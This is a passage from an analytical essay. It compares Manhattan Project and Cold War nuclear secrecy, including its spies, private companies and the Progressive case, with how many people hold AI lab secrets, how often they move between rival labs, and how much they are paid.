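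A DuPont employee therefore answered to both the company and the government, and owed the government secrecy whatever DuPont wanted. The worker had signed a pledge of silence, and the Espionage Act applied to anyone who broke it by giving away defense secrets, whoever employed them. The Army controlled access to the site, so DuPont could not keep someone at work whom security officers wanted removed. The Army also ran security at Union Carbide, so a worker who moved there remained under its control. The government controlled inventions too, and officials processed thousands of the project's patent claims in secret, enough to have made up about 1 percent of all American patents then in force.

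The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made this arrangement permanent by including contractors' employees in its rules on access. When General Electric took over Hanford from DuPont in September 1946, operators who stayed on changed employers but still answered to the federal government for keeping the same secrets.

Contractors still employ nearly all of the roughly 40,000 people who work at the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. That total overstates the number of weapon designers, since it includes accountants, guards and scientists in unrelated fields. Counting clearances would also overstate it, since many people who hold one never see a weapon design. The people who could design a complete weapon must be a small fraction of either total.

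### The insiders who passed secrets

*Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) counts at least four Soviet spies at wartime Los Alamos, and Los Alamos National Laboratory now lists the same four. A fifth insider, George Koval, spied for Soviet military intelligence (the GRU) at other Manhattan Project sites.

| Insider | Wartime site | Position | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Los Alamos | Physicist in the British mission | Confessed in 1950 |
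| David Greenglass | Los Alamos | Army machinist | Fuchs's courier led the FBI to him in 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | Los Alamos | Junior physicist, recruited from Harvard | FBI questioned him in 1951; public learned in 1995 |
| Oscar Seborer | Oak Ridge, then Los Alamos | Army technician | FBI learned from an informant in 1955; public learned in 2019 |
| George Koval | Oak Ridge, then Dayton, Ohio | Army technician | Public learned in 2007, when Russia honored him |

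The evidence against Seborer is thinner than that against the others at Los Alamos. Isidore Needleman, a lawyer who said he had been Seborer's go-between with the Soviets, told an FBI informant that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". A 1947 message from KGB headquarters mentions a source who had supplied information from Los Alamos and whose circumstances match Seborer's, but it describes the source's group as hardly used. Klehr and Haynes conclude that Seborer gave the Soviets something, but cannot say what.

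The list is probably incomplete. KGB records also implicate Russell McNutt, an engineer who reportedly passed on the layout of parts of the Oak Ridge plants. Clarence Hiskey, a project scientist in Chicago, met a GRU officer.

Three of the five spies were soldiers whom the Army had assigned to the project. Fuchs came with the British mission, and American officials relied on his clearance from the British government. Only Hall joined as a civilian recruit at a contractor's laboratory. Five cases are too few to show that soldiers were riskier than civilians, but they don't support the idea that secrets were safer with government employees.

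Vetting failed in different ways with Koval and Seborer. Koval was born in Iowa, but he had a chemistry degree from Moscow and was already working for the GRU when he joined the project. Seborer came from a family with extensive Communist ties. The Army needed people with engineering training and posted him to Oak Ridge, then Los Alamos. In July 1945 he helped monitor the ground shock from the first atomic explosion.

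Security officials began to worry about Seborer after the war, about four years too late to protect Los Alamos. In August 1949 the commander of the Navy laboratory where he then worked recommended removing him as a security risk, but a review board overruled the commander three weeks later. Seborer moved to another Navy job, where he was the only man in his unit without a clearance, and resigned in June 1951. A month later he sailed for Europe, and in 1952 he defected to the Soviet bloc. His reviewers had objected to his Communist associations, but none of them had suspected him of spying.

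Two of the four spies at Los Alamos, Greenglass and Seborer, were enlisted men in peripheral roles. Neither needed to understand the whole bomb to have a useful secret to leak. An estimate of how many people could have leaked one should therefore include many machinists and technicians whom *Life* would not have counted among its few dozen.

Turnover also deprived the Soviets of sources, because employees who left stopped learning new secrets, even though they remembered old ones. In its 1947 message, KGB headquarters complained that Hall, Greenglass and a third man, evidently Seborer, had all changed jobs for reasons beyond their control. Hall had gone to graduate school and Greenglass into a machine-shop business. Moscow wanted its officers to find out whether the third man could return to Los Alamos. Seborer applied for a civilian job there in May 1947 but withdrew a month later for unknown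 reasons.

### A rough disclosure rate for Los Alamos

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often people at Los Alamos became spies, though neither Wellerstein nor Klehr and Haynes calculate one. From its opening in the spring of 1943 to the end of August 1945, Los Alamos operated for about 2.4 years. If an average of 2,000 people worked in the laboratory over that period, including soldiers in technical jobs, the total is about 4,800 person-years. The four known spies among them amount to about one for every 1,200 person-years.

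The average staff of 2,000 is an assumption, since the staff grew quickly and Wellerstein's graph leaves out the soldiers. An average of 1,000 would give one known spy for every 600 person-years, and 3,000 would give one for every 1,800. That is between 0.06 and 0.17 percent of the staff for each year the laboratory operated.

Chance adds at least as much uncertainty. If spies turned up at random, a count of four would be consistent, at the usual 95 percent level, with an underlying average of about one to ten. The calculation also leaves out any spies who were never discovered, which is a concern because the public didn't learn of the fourth until 2019. And it counts only people who deliberately helped a foreign power. Across the whole project, security officers also investigated more than 1,500 cases of "loose talk", though some may have revealed nothing important.

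Despite its faults, this rate is more informative than one for the project as a whole. Five known insiders among roughly half a million hires would be one in 100,000, but that figure overstates the project's security because most of the people hired knew nothing that a foreign government would want. Four of the five insiders spent time at Los Alamos, which had only a small share of the workforce but held the secrets of the bomb's design.

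### One authority over many employers

The University of California employed many of the people who designed the bomb, but senior government officials decided whether to publish what they had learned. Days before the attack on Hiroshima, officials were still arguing over whether to release the Smyth Report, a technical and administrative history of the project. The British, whose consent the Americans needed under a 1943 agreement, strongly resisted. President Harry Truman settled the matter only after both bombs had fallen. As a second authority with a veto, Britain made publication harder, whereas a second party free to publish would have made it easier.

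Premise 1 is therefore wrong about the workforce but largely right about the people who knew the secrets. Hundreds of thousands of people worked on the bomb, mostly for private employers, and they changed jobs often, but perhaps only a few thousand knew what they were making. One government controlled what those few thousand had access to, paid for their work whichever company or university employed them, and was the only lawful customer for a bomb designer's skills. If AI secrets are harder to keep, the size and mobility of the AI workforce cannot be the whole reason, because the Manhattan Project's workforce was also large and mobile. The comparison depends on how many people know each AI secret and whether any single authority has similar control over them.

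## Nuclear knowledge held outside the cleared workforce

The American government could decide what DuPont's employees said about Hanford because it paid DuPont and controlled the site. After the war it had to deal with companies that did nuclear research for their own profit, engineers who carried their knowledge across borders, and a journalist who had never signed a secrecy agreement. They were more like today's AI researchers than the staff of Los Alamos were, and attempts to keep them quiet had mixed results.

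### Private research on gas centrifuges

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning a uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outward, leaving more of the rarer uranium-235 near the middle. One machine separates very little, so a plant links many of them in a "cascade". The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and they can fit in a building small enough to hide.

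In 1960 several American companies considered developing centrifuges. According to Richard Hewlett, the Department of Energy's chief historian, the Atomic Energy Commission could not simply refuse them, because private companies in Western Europe had done much of the research that made centrifuges attractive, and American policy was to win the world market for nuclear technology. Hewlett's study was printed with the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

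In April 1961 the commission extended the security rules of its permit system to centrifuge research by companies that were not seeking access to its files. Its staff soon doubted that this was enough. Many of the engineers developing related commercial devices had once worked on classified projects, and the staff feared that declassifying the devices would encourage other engineers with that background to take their ideas to industry.

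The staff therefore drafted a regulation, Part 26, that would have required a permit to share nuclear secrets a company had discovered for itself. Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, doubted in 1965 that Congress had meant to authorize such a drastic step without mentioning it. The New York City Bar Association thought the rule unconstitutional and called its basis in the statute "fragile". The commission abandoned the rule in 1969, after five years of redrafting.

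According to Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, the commission asked four companies with permits to stop their centrifuge research in the mid-to-late 1960s, and all four complied without the commission using the rule. Companies in the nuclear industry had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the commission, which was their regulator and often their customer. When their trade association reviewed an early draft of Part 26, its main worry was that the commission would let trade secrets reach competitors, and it raised no constitutional objection until later.

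### KMS Fusion

In 1969 KMS Industries, a Michigan company, set out to generate electricity by firing lasers at pellets of hydrogen fuel to compress them until their atomic nuclei fused. Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, came up with the idea, and the company's founder, Keeve "Kip" Siegel, provided the money. A hydrogen bomb also works by compressing fusion fuel, and Brueckner had learned how the bomb does this while consulting at Los Alamos in 1953.

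Brueckner told the government about his results in October 1969, and officials ordered him and Siegel to stop work at once. When the two men persisted, officials threatened Brueckner with jail, according to Scienceline's *The twisted tale of laser fusion* (2015), which reports a lecture by Wellerstein. Officials suspected him of profiting from secrets he had learned as a government contractor. Brueckner resented the accusation, but almost forty years later, in Wellerstein's *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (2008), he accepted that knowing about the hydrogen bomb had influenced his early designs in some way. Perhaps nobody, including Brueckner, could have separated what he invented from what he learned while cleared.

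The commission let the work resume under a contract that paid KMS nothing but gave the commission a legal basis for controlling what the company learned, which Part 26 had not. In July 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission's *Classification Bulletin WNP-35* (1970) listed calculations and experiments on compressing material with lasers as secret Restricted Data. That October the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on one of Brueckner's patent applications and kept it in force for four years. Wellerstein found signs in Brueckner's papers that the project was limited to American citizens who had not worked on military lasers, although Brueckner did not remember either restriction. Brueckner recalled the commission as strict but fair, and thought it had delayed him by only a few months. Wellerstein notes that relations seem less friendly in the letters from the time.

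The government had stopped KMS from publishing its idea for laser fusion, and Siegel began telling newspapers that it was silencing his company. In May 1972 the government let John Nuckolls, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory who had worked on laser fusion since 1960, speak about it at a public conference. Nuckolls outlined a version of the same idea in *Nature* that September, and KMS lost most of its head start.

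At Livermore, Nuckolls had developed another method, in which lasers heat a metal cavity and X-rays from the cavity compress the pellet. This method is closer to the design of a hydrogen bomb, and the government kept it secret until 1992, according to *From KMS Fusion to HB11 Energy and Xcimer Energy* (Mehlhorn, 2024).

KMS detected neutrons from fusion in 1974 but was still far from building a power plant. Brueckner had underestimated the laser energy he needed by a factor of about a thousand. Siegel had a fatal stroke in 1975 while asking Congress for support. The company then depended largely on government money and became an ordinary nuclear contractor. It eventually made fuel pellets for the government's own laser program, and it closed in 1993 after losing that contract.

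### SILEX

On June 26, 2001, the Department of Energy classified parts of SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium. Silex Systems, an Australian company, had developed the process, and USEC, an American enrichment company, had acquired it. An official described the procedure as "non-adversarial", and the owners did not contest the decision, according to *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), an article in the Federation of American Scientists newsletter Secrecy News.

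The department was following a procedure it adopted in 1998, after public interest groups criticized the classification of private ideas. The procedure allowed only the secretary of energy or the deputy secretary to classify such ideas, in writing and with a public notice. The first such notice covered SILEX, but the government had classified private technology before. Officials later told Secrecy News about two earlier cases, KMS and another laser enrichment method. They also pointed to a 1972 notice that "any person" who had demonstrated a way of separating isotopes should report it to the commission for guidance. In 1980 the department was maintaining secrecy orders on 76 privately owned patent applications, so private inventors were subject to secrecy rules more often than the few famous cases suggest.

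Silex and USEC had little to gain from fighting the government over secrecy, because a company that published the process against the government's wishes would have lost its own business. According to Silex's own account, *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology*, the United States and Australia signed an agreement in 2000 to let the process be used commercially in America, and both governments classified the process the following year. Any American plant would also need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Department of Energy owned the most convenient raw material, and in 2016 it agreed to sell the plant's developer more than 200,000 tonnes of depleted uranium left over from older plants.

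The regulator licensed a SILEX plant in North Carolina despite objections from FAS and other arms control advocates that the process carried a particular risk of spreading nuclear weapons. Classification could hide the details from a foreign government, but a commercial plant would show that the method worked.

### Gernot Zippe and the Soviet centrifuge

The Soviet Union had far more power over Gernot Zippe than the United States had over Siegel. The Soviets captured Zippe, an Austrian scientist, in the war and put him to work on centrifuges. He helped develop a short, simple machine that ran reliably, which American engineers had not managed during the Manhattan Project. The Soviets let him go home in the mid-1950s.

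American intelligence soon found Zippe, and the Atomic Energy Commission brought him to Washington in early 1957 for a full briefing on the Soviet program, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). From 1958 to 1960 he reproduced his Soviet work in a small laboratory at the University of Virginia. Union Carbide, a commission contractor, then drew on the design. Within fifteen months, a team of at most fifteen people had learned to make every part and had run a working cascade.

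Soviet secrecy about the gas centrifuge had depended on keeping Zippe inside the country. Once he left, no Soviet court could punish him for talking, and Western governments and companies were eager to employ him. He could rebuild the centrifuge from memory, without smuggling out a blueprint.

In 1964 Union Carbide also estimated how much time this kind of knowledge would save. Its analysts thought that an advanced industrial country would need eight years to build a centrifuge plant by itself, but only five with some knowledge of American developments. For a country with limited industry, the same knowledge would cut the time from nine years to seven. A country with almost no industry could not build a plant alone, but might in about nine years with foreign advisers, American knowledge and imported equipment. These were a contractor's forecasts, but they suggest that secrecy could delay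 a determined country by two or three years and that a shortage of industry could delay it for longer.

The commission also worried about West Germany and the Netherlands, where centrifuge research was still unclassified in 1960. An American official pointed out that classifying the work at home would achieve little if the Germans kept theirs open. The State Department feared that the Germans would refuse to classify their research, because sudden secrecy might make their neighbors suspect a bomb program. The commission's staff also recommended controls on centrifuge exports and the uranium trade, since classification could protect only the latest improvements. Both countries eventually classified their work, and with Britain they formed Urenco, a consortium that built enrichment plants.

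### What A. Q. Khan's vetting missed

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had studied in West Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium. In 1972 he joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that subcontracted for Urenco's Dutch partner. The Dutch security service checked him and approved him for less sensitive work, so he was not strictly outside the vetted workforce. He had lived in Europe for about a decade, had a Dutch-speaking wife and seemed settled.

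A few months after India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, and offered to help his country make a bomb. A background check in 1972 could not have discovered this offer, which came two years later. The investigators could have given more weight to his ties to Pakistan, which had lost a war to India only months before FDO hired him, but thousands of loyal employees across Europe also had relatives in countries with enemies.

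FDO's failure to enforce the limits of Khan's clearance is harder to excuse. The firm took him to the enrichment plant at Almelo soon after he started. In the autumn of 1974 it had him translate German documents about an advanced centrifuge, which gave him more than two weeks with some of Urenco's most sensitive designs. His languages made him useful to Urenco, a three-country consortium whose staff had to read one another's technical reports. His clearance did not cover the work, but people at the plant apparently assumed that a colleague already in the building was allowed to be there.

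By October 1975 FDO had moved Khan off centrifuge work because of suspicions about him. In December he went to Pakistan and did not come back. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information and sentenced him to four years in prison, but an appeals court overturned the conviction two years later because prosecutors had not properly served him with the summons. The sentence had posed little threat to him because he was in Pakistan, running its enrichment program.

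Pakistan still had to build the machines. It bought what it needed from several suppliers and set up a secret plant at Kahuta. Much of this was dual-use equipment, which has both civilian and military uses. The National Security Archive calls the American effort to stop Pakistan "half-hearted", because Washington had other Cold War priorities. Khan later passed the technology to Iran and North Korea.

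### United States v. The Progressive

Howard Morland, writing for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, wanted to show that secrecy around hydrogen bombs kept the public out of a debate it was entitled to join. He pieced together how the parts of the bomb worked from his reading and from what weapons scientists told him. His reading included an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, who had worked out the main idea behind the bomb with the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam in 1951. Morland maintained that he had used only information the government had already allowed to become public.

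The Department of Energy received a copy in February 1979 and was asked to check its technical accuracy. Officials decided that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, so the government asked a federal court for a prior restraint. On March 26 Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction that barred the magazine from publishing while the case continued. He described a choice between "the right to continued life and the right to freedom of the press".

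Government lawyers conceded that some of the secrets were scattered through public sources, but argued that nobody before Morland had put them together correctly. To prove this, they had to confirm that he had done so, and Defense Secretary Harold Brown swore that the article correctly described the basic principles of the bomb. The department's own rules forbade its weapons experts to confirm or deny such articles. Several physicists at government laboratories complained that the sworn statements were themselves a serious breach of security.

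Meanwhile Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons, decided the government was treating Morland unfairly. In August he sent an eighteen-page letter containing much the same information to three members of Congress and several newspapers. The department tried to warn every recipient. On September 15 the government obtained an order against *The Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley that was about to print the letter. The next day *The Madison Press Connection*, a small Wisconsin paper that officials hadn't known had a copy, printed it in full.

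The Justice Department dropped both cases a day later because there was no longer a secret to protect. The court orders it had obtained bound only the publishers it knew about. Anyone with a copy of the letter might publish it, so the government had to find each holder and get a court order before the letter was printed.

An appeals court had heard arguments on September 13 but never ruled, so the case left open whether the government may stop people from publishing weapons information they worked out without access to classified material. The closest guidance was the Supreme Court's 1971 refusal to block newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in that case supplied the test of direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Publishing a description of a hydrogen bomb may not meet that test, because a reader would still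 need years of work, a large industry and an atomic bomb to trigger the weapon. Judge Warren thought the potential harm was so great that he should not take the chance, and no higher court has ruled on whether he was right.

It also remained unsettled whether the Atomic Energy Act covers private ideas. Warren found that the law was not too vague or too broad, but he did not directly address the born secret doctrine. Mary Cheh, a law professor at George Washington University, argued in 1980 that Congress had never clearly applied the act to information developed without government help. She thought that if Congress had done so, the law would almost certainly violate the First Amendment.

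Punishing the publishers afterward looked no easier, because prosecutors would have had to convince a jury that Morland or Hansen intended or expected harm, as the act requires. In September 1980 the government announced that it would not prosecute anyone. *The Progressive* still had to pay about $250,000 in legal costs, which might well discourage another small magazine. When Representative Paul McCloskey asked a department lawyer whether the threat of the law was a more important weapon than the law itself, the lawyer answered that this "may very well be true".

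That threat affected people with clearances most. Livermore opened an administrative investigation into Hugh DeWitt, one of its physicists, partly over classified information in a statement he had written for the case. Four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator to complain about the government's own disclosures, and the department classified their letter for almost eleven months, even though it had appeared in print.

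### Whether secrecy or scarce equipment limited the damage

These cases may show that secrecy fails once knowledge leaves the cleared workforce. They may also show that losing control of the knowledge did limited harm, because a weapon also requires materials and equipment that governments could control. The table shows the outcome of each attempt at secrecy and what a would-be bomb maker would still have lacked.

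| Holder | Legal tool | Did the secret hold? | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| American centrifuge companies | Permits, then a request to stop | Yes, but Europeans continued the research | A full cascade and uranium |
| KMS Fusion | Stop order, unpaid contract, patent secrecy order | Mostly, until the government published in 1972 | Much more powerful lasers |
| Silex Systems and USEC | Classification by two governments | Largely | A plant and uranium |
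| Gernot Zippe | None after he left the Soviet Union | No | A full cascade and uranium |
| A. Q. Khan | Limited clearance, later a Dutch prosecution | No | Parts, which suppliers sold to Pakistan |
| Howard Morland and Charles Hansen | Court orders against publishers | No | An atomic bomb and fusion fuel |

The cases of Zippe, Morland and Hansen support the first reading. Khan's fits it less well, since he took the designs while working for a firm that had vetted him. The companies' cases contradict it. They all started their research outside the government's program, yet the government kept them quiet for years with a legal claim that its own Justice Department had doubted. Having something to lose mattered more than having a clearance. The companies cooperated because they wanted permits, contracts, licenses or uranium that only a government could provide.

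The second reading has a long history. Wilson notes that Oppenheimer wanted to control nuclear materials more than written knowledge. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 took a similar approach, with inspections to stop countries from diverting nuclear material into weapons. Some of the best evidence for this reading comes from the Progressive case. Almost anyone has been able to read about the design of a hydrogen bomb since 1979, but no public evidence links any country's bomb to Morland's article, as one would expect if the hard part is getting an atomic bomb first.

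Khan's network sold Libya centrifuge parts and the design of an atomic bomb. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying more parts, and two months later Libya gave up its nuclear weapons program without having built a working enrichment plant. It had the bomb design but lacked the equipment and enough people who knew how to use it.

Pakistan is the strongest evidence against relying on equipment controls. It could produce uranium for weapons by the mid-1980s, about ten years after Khan came home. Union Carbide had predicted seven to nine years for countries with little industry and outside help, so export controls may not have slowed Pakistan much. Many of the parts had ordinary industrial uses, and the companies selling them had often broken no law.

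On balance, the second reading explains more of the record. It accounts for Libya and the hydrogen bomb article as well as the companies, which needed government approval to obtain uranium and build plants. But it holds only where the missing ingredient is scarce and its suppliers refuse to sell. It is little reassurance when people can use a secret with equipment they already own, which may be the case for some findings about what an AI model can do.

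## Who does AI research and who holds its secrets

The workforce argument's second premise is that many people hold AI secrets, that they move between jobs, and that no state employs them. The field may well include hundreds of thousands of people, but most of them have never seen a frontier lab's code, so the number who could leak a secret is much smaller.

### The size of the field

Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, so estimates of their number rely on their public activity. Three machine learning conferences, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS, attract much of the field's academic work. ICML received 24,661 main-track submissions in 2026 (ICML, 2026). ICLR received 19,809 for the same year, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*, and NeurIPS considered 21,575 in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020. The total is about 66,000 submissions in one annual cycle. Each conference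 accepted roughly a quarter of its submissions.

Estimating how many people wrote the 66,000 papers takes some guesswork. If the average paper has five authors, the papers would list 330,000 names, but many names would repeat because some researchers join several papers and authors resubmit rejected work to the next conference. If each person appeared two to four times, the papers would represent roughly 80,000 to 165,000 people.

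This estimate leaves out engineers who never write papers and researchers who publish elsewhere, and it counts a student with one rejected paper the same as a senior scientist at OpenAI. Adding the engineers could bring the field to several hundred thousand people, depending on how loosely one defines AI research.

Conference attendance gives a lower figure. ICML had 20,456 people on site when it opened in 2026, about three times as many as in 2019. Only about 8,000 took part in 2025, and the field cannot have more than doubled in a year, so attendance must also depend on other things, such as the conference's location. Attendance also leaves out authors who cannot afford the trip and includes recruiters.

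A count of industry researchers is more useful for a question about secrets. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported an analysis by Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks where technical specialists work. In August 2026, Zeki found 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. It counted research scientists, machine learning engineers and similar staff, but not managers, executives, interns or customer-facing staff. Zeki relied on public information, so it may have missed people who keep their jobs off the internet, and security-conscious employees may be among the most likely to do that.

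### The staff of the frontier labs

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), citing the company's registration filing for its stock market listing. The company had roughly 940 at the end of 2024, so at least four in five of its employees had joined in the 21 months since. This gives a security officer little past conduct to judge them by.

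The other leading labs have also grown quickly. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* put OpenAI's staff at 375 in February 2023, when Anthropic had about 85 people. By March 2026 OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters could not verify. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to hire salespeople and specialists who help businesses use its products, as well as researchers. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind had 4,013 employees in March 2026, about twice as many as in 2023. That estimate may leave out people who work on the same models but are formally employed by Google.

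By these counts, which come from different months and include lawyers and recruiters, the three AI labs together had about 13,800 employees. That is about a third of the roughly 40,000 people who work at the three American nuclear weapons laboratories. Adding Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese labs would narrow the gap, and OpenAI alone may have hired thousands since March. Still, the weapons laboratories manage to keep secrets with more employees, so headcount alone does not explain why AI secrets would be harder to keep.

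Headcount may also become a poorer measure of how much research a lab does. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's AI agents can now do some well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

### How many people can reach one secret

Within a lab, access varies by job. A recruiter may know nothing that a competitor's engineers would want, while someone who maintains the servers may be able to copy a model without understanding how it was trained. Just Security refers to "the few who could move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards", but gives no number. A larger group can query unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities but cannot copy the weights.

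The number of people who work on safety is a reasonable starting point for estimating how many would know about a finding on dangerous capabilities. The research institute LawAI found in *Building AI Surge Capacity* that companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security. Not all of them test models for weapons knowledge, but some executives and engineers outside that group would also see the results. A few dozen people might therefore know about an alarming finding at first, and several hundred once the company had discussed how to respond.

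The author list of a major paper gives a rough idea of how many people work out an important method. DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has 29 authors. More people presumably knew the method before publication, since colleagues read internal documents, attend talks and share code. Zeki found that 13 of the 29 authors have since left DeepMind. If DeepMind had kept the method secret instead of publishing it, those 13 people would now know it without working there.

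| Group | Rough size | Weakness of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Authors who submit to the three conferences | 80,000 to 165,000 | Depends on guesses about authors per paper and papers per author |
| Research and advanced engineering staff at ten companies | 20,900 | Uses only public information |
| All staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 13,800 | Includes nontechnical staff and mixes dates |
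| Safety and security researchers at leading AI companies | Hundreds | Not an exact count |
| Named authors of AlphaFold2 | 29 | Leaves out colleagues who knew the method |

The groups overlap but are not nested, since the three labs' total includes salespeople whom Zeki's count excludes. "Hundreds of thousands" is defensible only for the whole field, and that number matters for rediscovery. The relevant number for leaks is probably between a few dozen and a few thousand, depending on the secret and on how freely the lab shares information internally. Perhaps 2,000 people worked at Los Alamos during the war, which is within the same range.

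An AI method would be harder to keep secret if several labs found it independently. If 200 people at each of five labs knew the method, the total would be 1,000, still fewer than wartime Los Alamos employed. But any of the five companies could publish it without the others' permission, whereas the University of California could not publish the bomb design without the government's.

### Work that the labs no longer publish

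Labs used to publish much of what they now keep secret. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. According to the report, which Nolan summarizes, the changes made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in Google's products or give away commercially valuable techniques. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research.

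People outside the labs can't tell what share of the labs' work goes unpublished, because they don't know how much the labs have discovered. Conference totals don't measure it either, since the open literature can grow while covering less of what the best models depend on. Submissions to NeurIPS more than doubled over the same years in which companies became more secretive.

A six-month embargo is short by nuclear standards, but RAND researchers estimate that some AI insights stay useful for only weeks. An embargo can therefore protect a small improvement for as long as it is useful, but it would protect a more lasting idea for only the first part of its useful life, unless the company then decided not to publish it.

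Keeping researchers from publishing can also make them want to leave. Gregory Breit's 1940 committee promised physicists credit for the papers it withheld, but a DeepMind researcher who waits out an embargo may see a rival publish first. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, pointed out that DeepMind lost staff at the same time as its publication rules became stricter, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. The rules are at most one cause, since current and former employees also told Nolan about low morale, better offers elsewhere and a shift from open-ended science toward products. If the rules did drive people away, they sent people who knew DeepMind's secrets to its competitors.

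### Moves between rivals

Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI, all direct competitors. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. Within a day John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis acknowledged in Semafor's *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis says Google’s still winning AI talent* that there was "a lot of talent movement between all the leading labs".

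Most employees stay for at least a while, however. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks the careers of more than 650 million professionals, found that Anthropic had kept 80 percent of the people it hired over the previous two years, DeepMind 78 percent and OpenAI 67 percent (Fortune 2025). Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and the ratio for moves from DeepMind to Anthropic was almost eleven to one.

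These labs lose people much more slowly than the Manhattan Project did. Even among plant operators at Oak Ridge, more than half of any group would have left within a year. So AI workers do not quit unusually often, but those who leave can do similar work for a competitor. A researcher who leaves DeepMind can do almost the same work at Anthropic, though a noncompete agreement sometimes delays the move. Someone who left the Y-12 plant in 1944 had no competing uranium enrichment company to join.

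Zeki also compared hiring with departures. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only two. In 2025 the ratio was 3 for Meta, 5.7 for OpenAI and 22 for Anthropic. The ratio can fall because hiring slows or because more people leave, so it does not show how many secrets DeepMind lost. Hiring also affects secrecy, because a lab that recruits heavily from its rivals acquires people who know the rivals' methods, even if it tells them not to use those methods.

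Some researchers leave to start companies. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London after nearly thirteen years at the lab and raised $1.1 billion in its first major funding round. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's longtime chief scientist, left with three prominent colleagues to start Discovery Loop. Hurd told Nolan that an unusually large number of people were starting their own companies and "bringing some of their friends with them". According to Semafor, investors routinely fund new companies based on where the founders used to work.

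Researchers also return to former employers. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines, announced in the summer of 2026 that she was leaving, and within days a news outlet reported that she was rejoining OpenAI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) counts her as the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year. A researcher who returns in this way has learned confidential information at both companies and may owe secrecy to each.

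A startup can publish whatever its own staff discover, but its founders' old secrets still belong to their former employer. Staff who know what their former lab tried are well placed to rediscover what it found. Each new lab therefore adds another party that is free to publish, and it can make these rediscoveries faster than its small staff would suggest.

### Pay

*Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) calculates from the company's updated prospectus that each employee cost Anthropic an average of $106,920 a month in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's British arm, which had an average of only 110 employees in 2025, spent about £2.3 million per employee that year, mostly on salaries and share awards, according to *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). At both companies, a few very large awards could have raised the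 average well above what a typical employee received.

High pay can help a company keep secrets. An employee who is waiting to receive shares has a lot to lose if fired for a leak, much as KMS Fusion and Silex Systems had contracts and licenses to lose by defying the government. High pay also makes bribery more expensive, since a foreign intelligence service would have to offer a researcher on £2 million a year far more than one once paid an Army machinist.

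But high pay does not keep a researcher at a company if a rival will match it. Kabir mentions a researcher who left Meta after a year, despite having been recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. The wartime government could limit such bidding because it controlled salaries on the bomb project. No official has similar power over what one AI company offers another's staff.

### Foreign researchers and the reach of the state

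The last part of the premise, that no state employs the people who hold the secrets, is mostly right for the United States. LawAI found that the national laboratories and a few federal agencies have small teams with relevant expertise, but that the vast majority of the country's AI security specialists work outside government, in companies, universities and nonprofits.

The U.S. government could try to give these people security clearances without hiring them, as it does for its contractors' employees. Citizenship would be an immediate obstacle. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. Just Security cites this estimate without defining "leading". The figure overstates how many would be ineligible for clearances, because it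 includes immigrants who have become citizens and Americans who studied abroad. LawAI says only that noncitizens make up a "significant portion" of the AI experts in the country.

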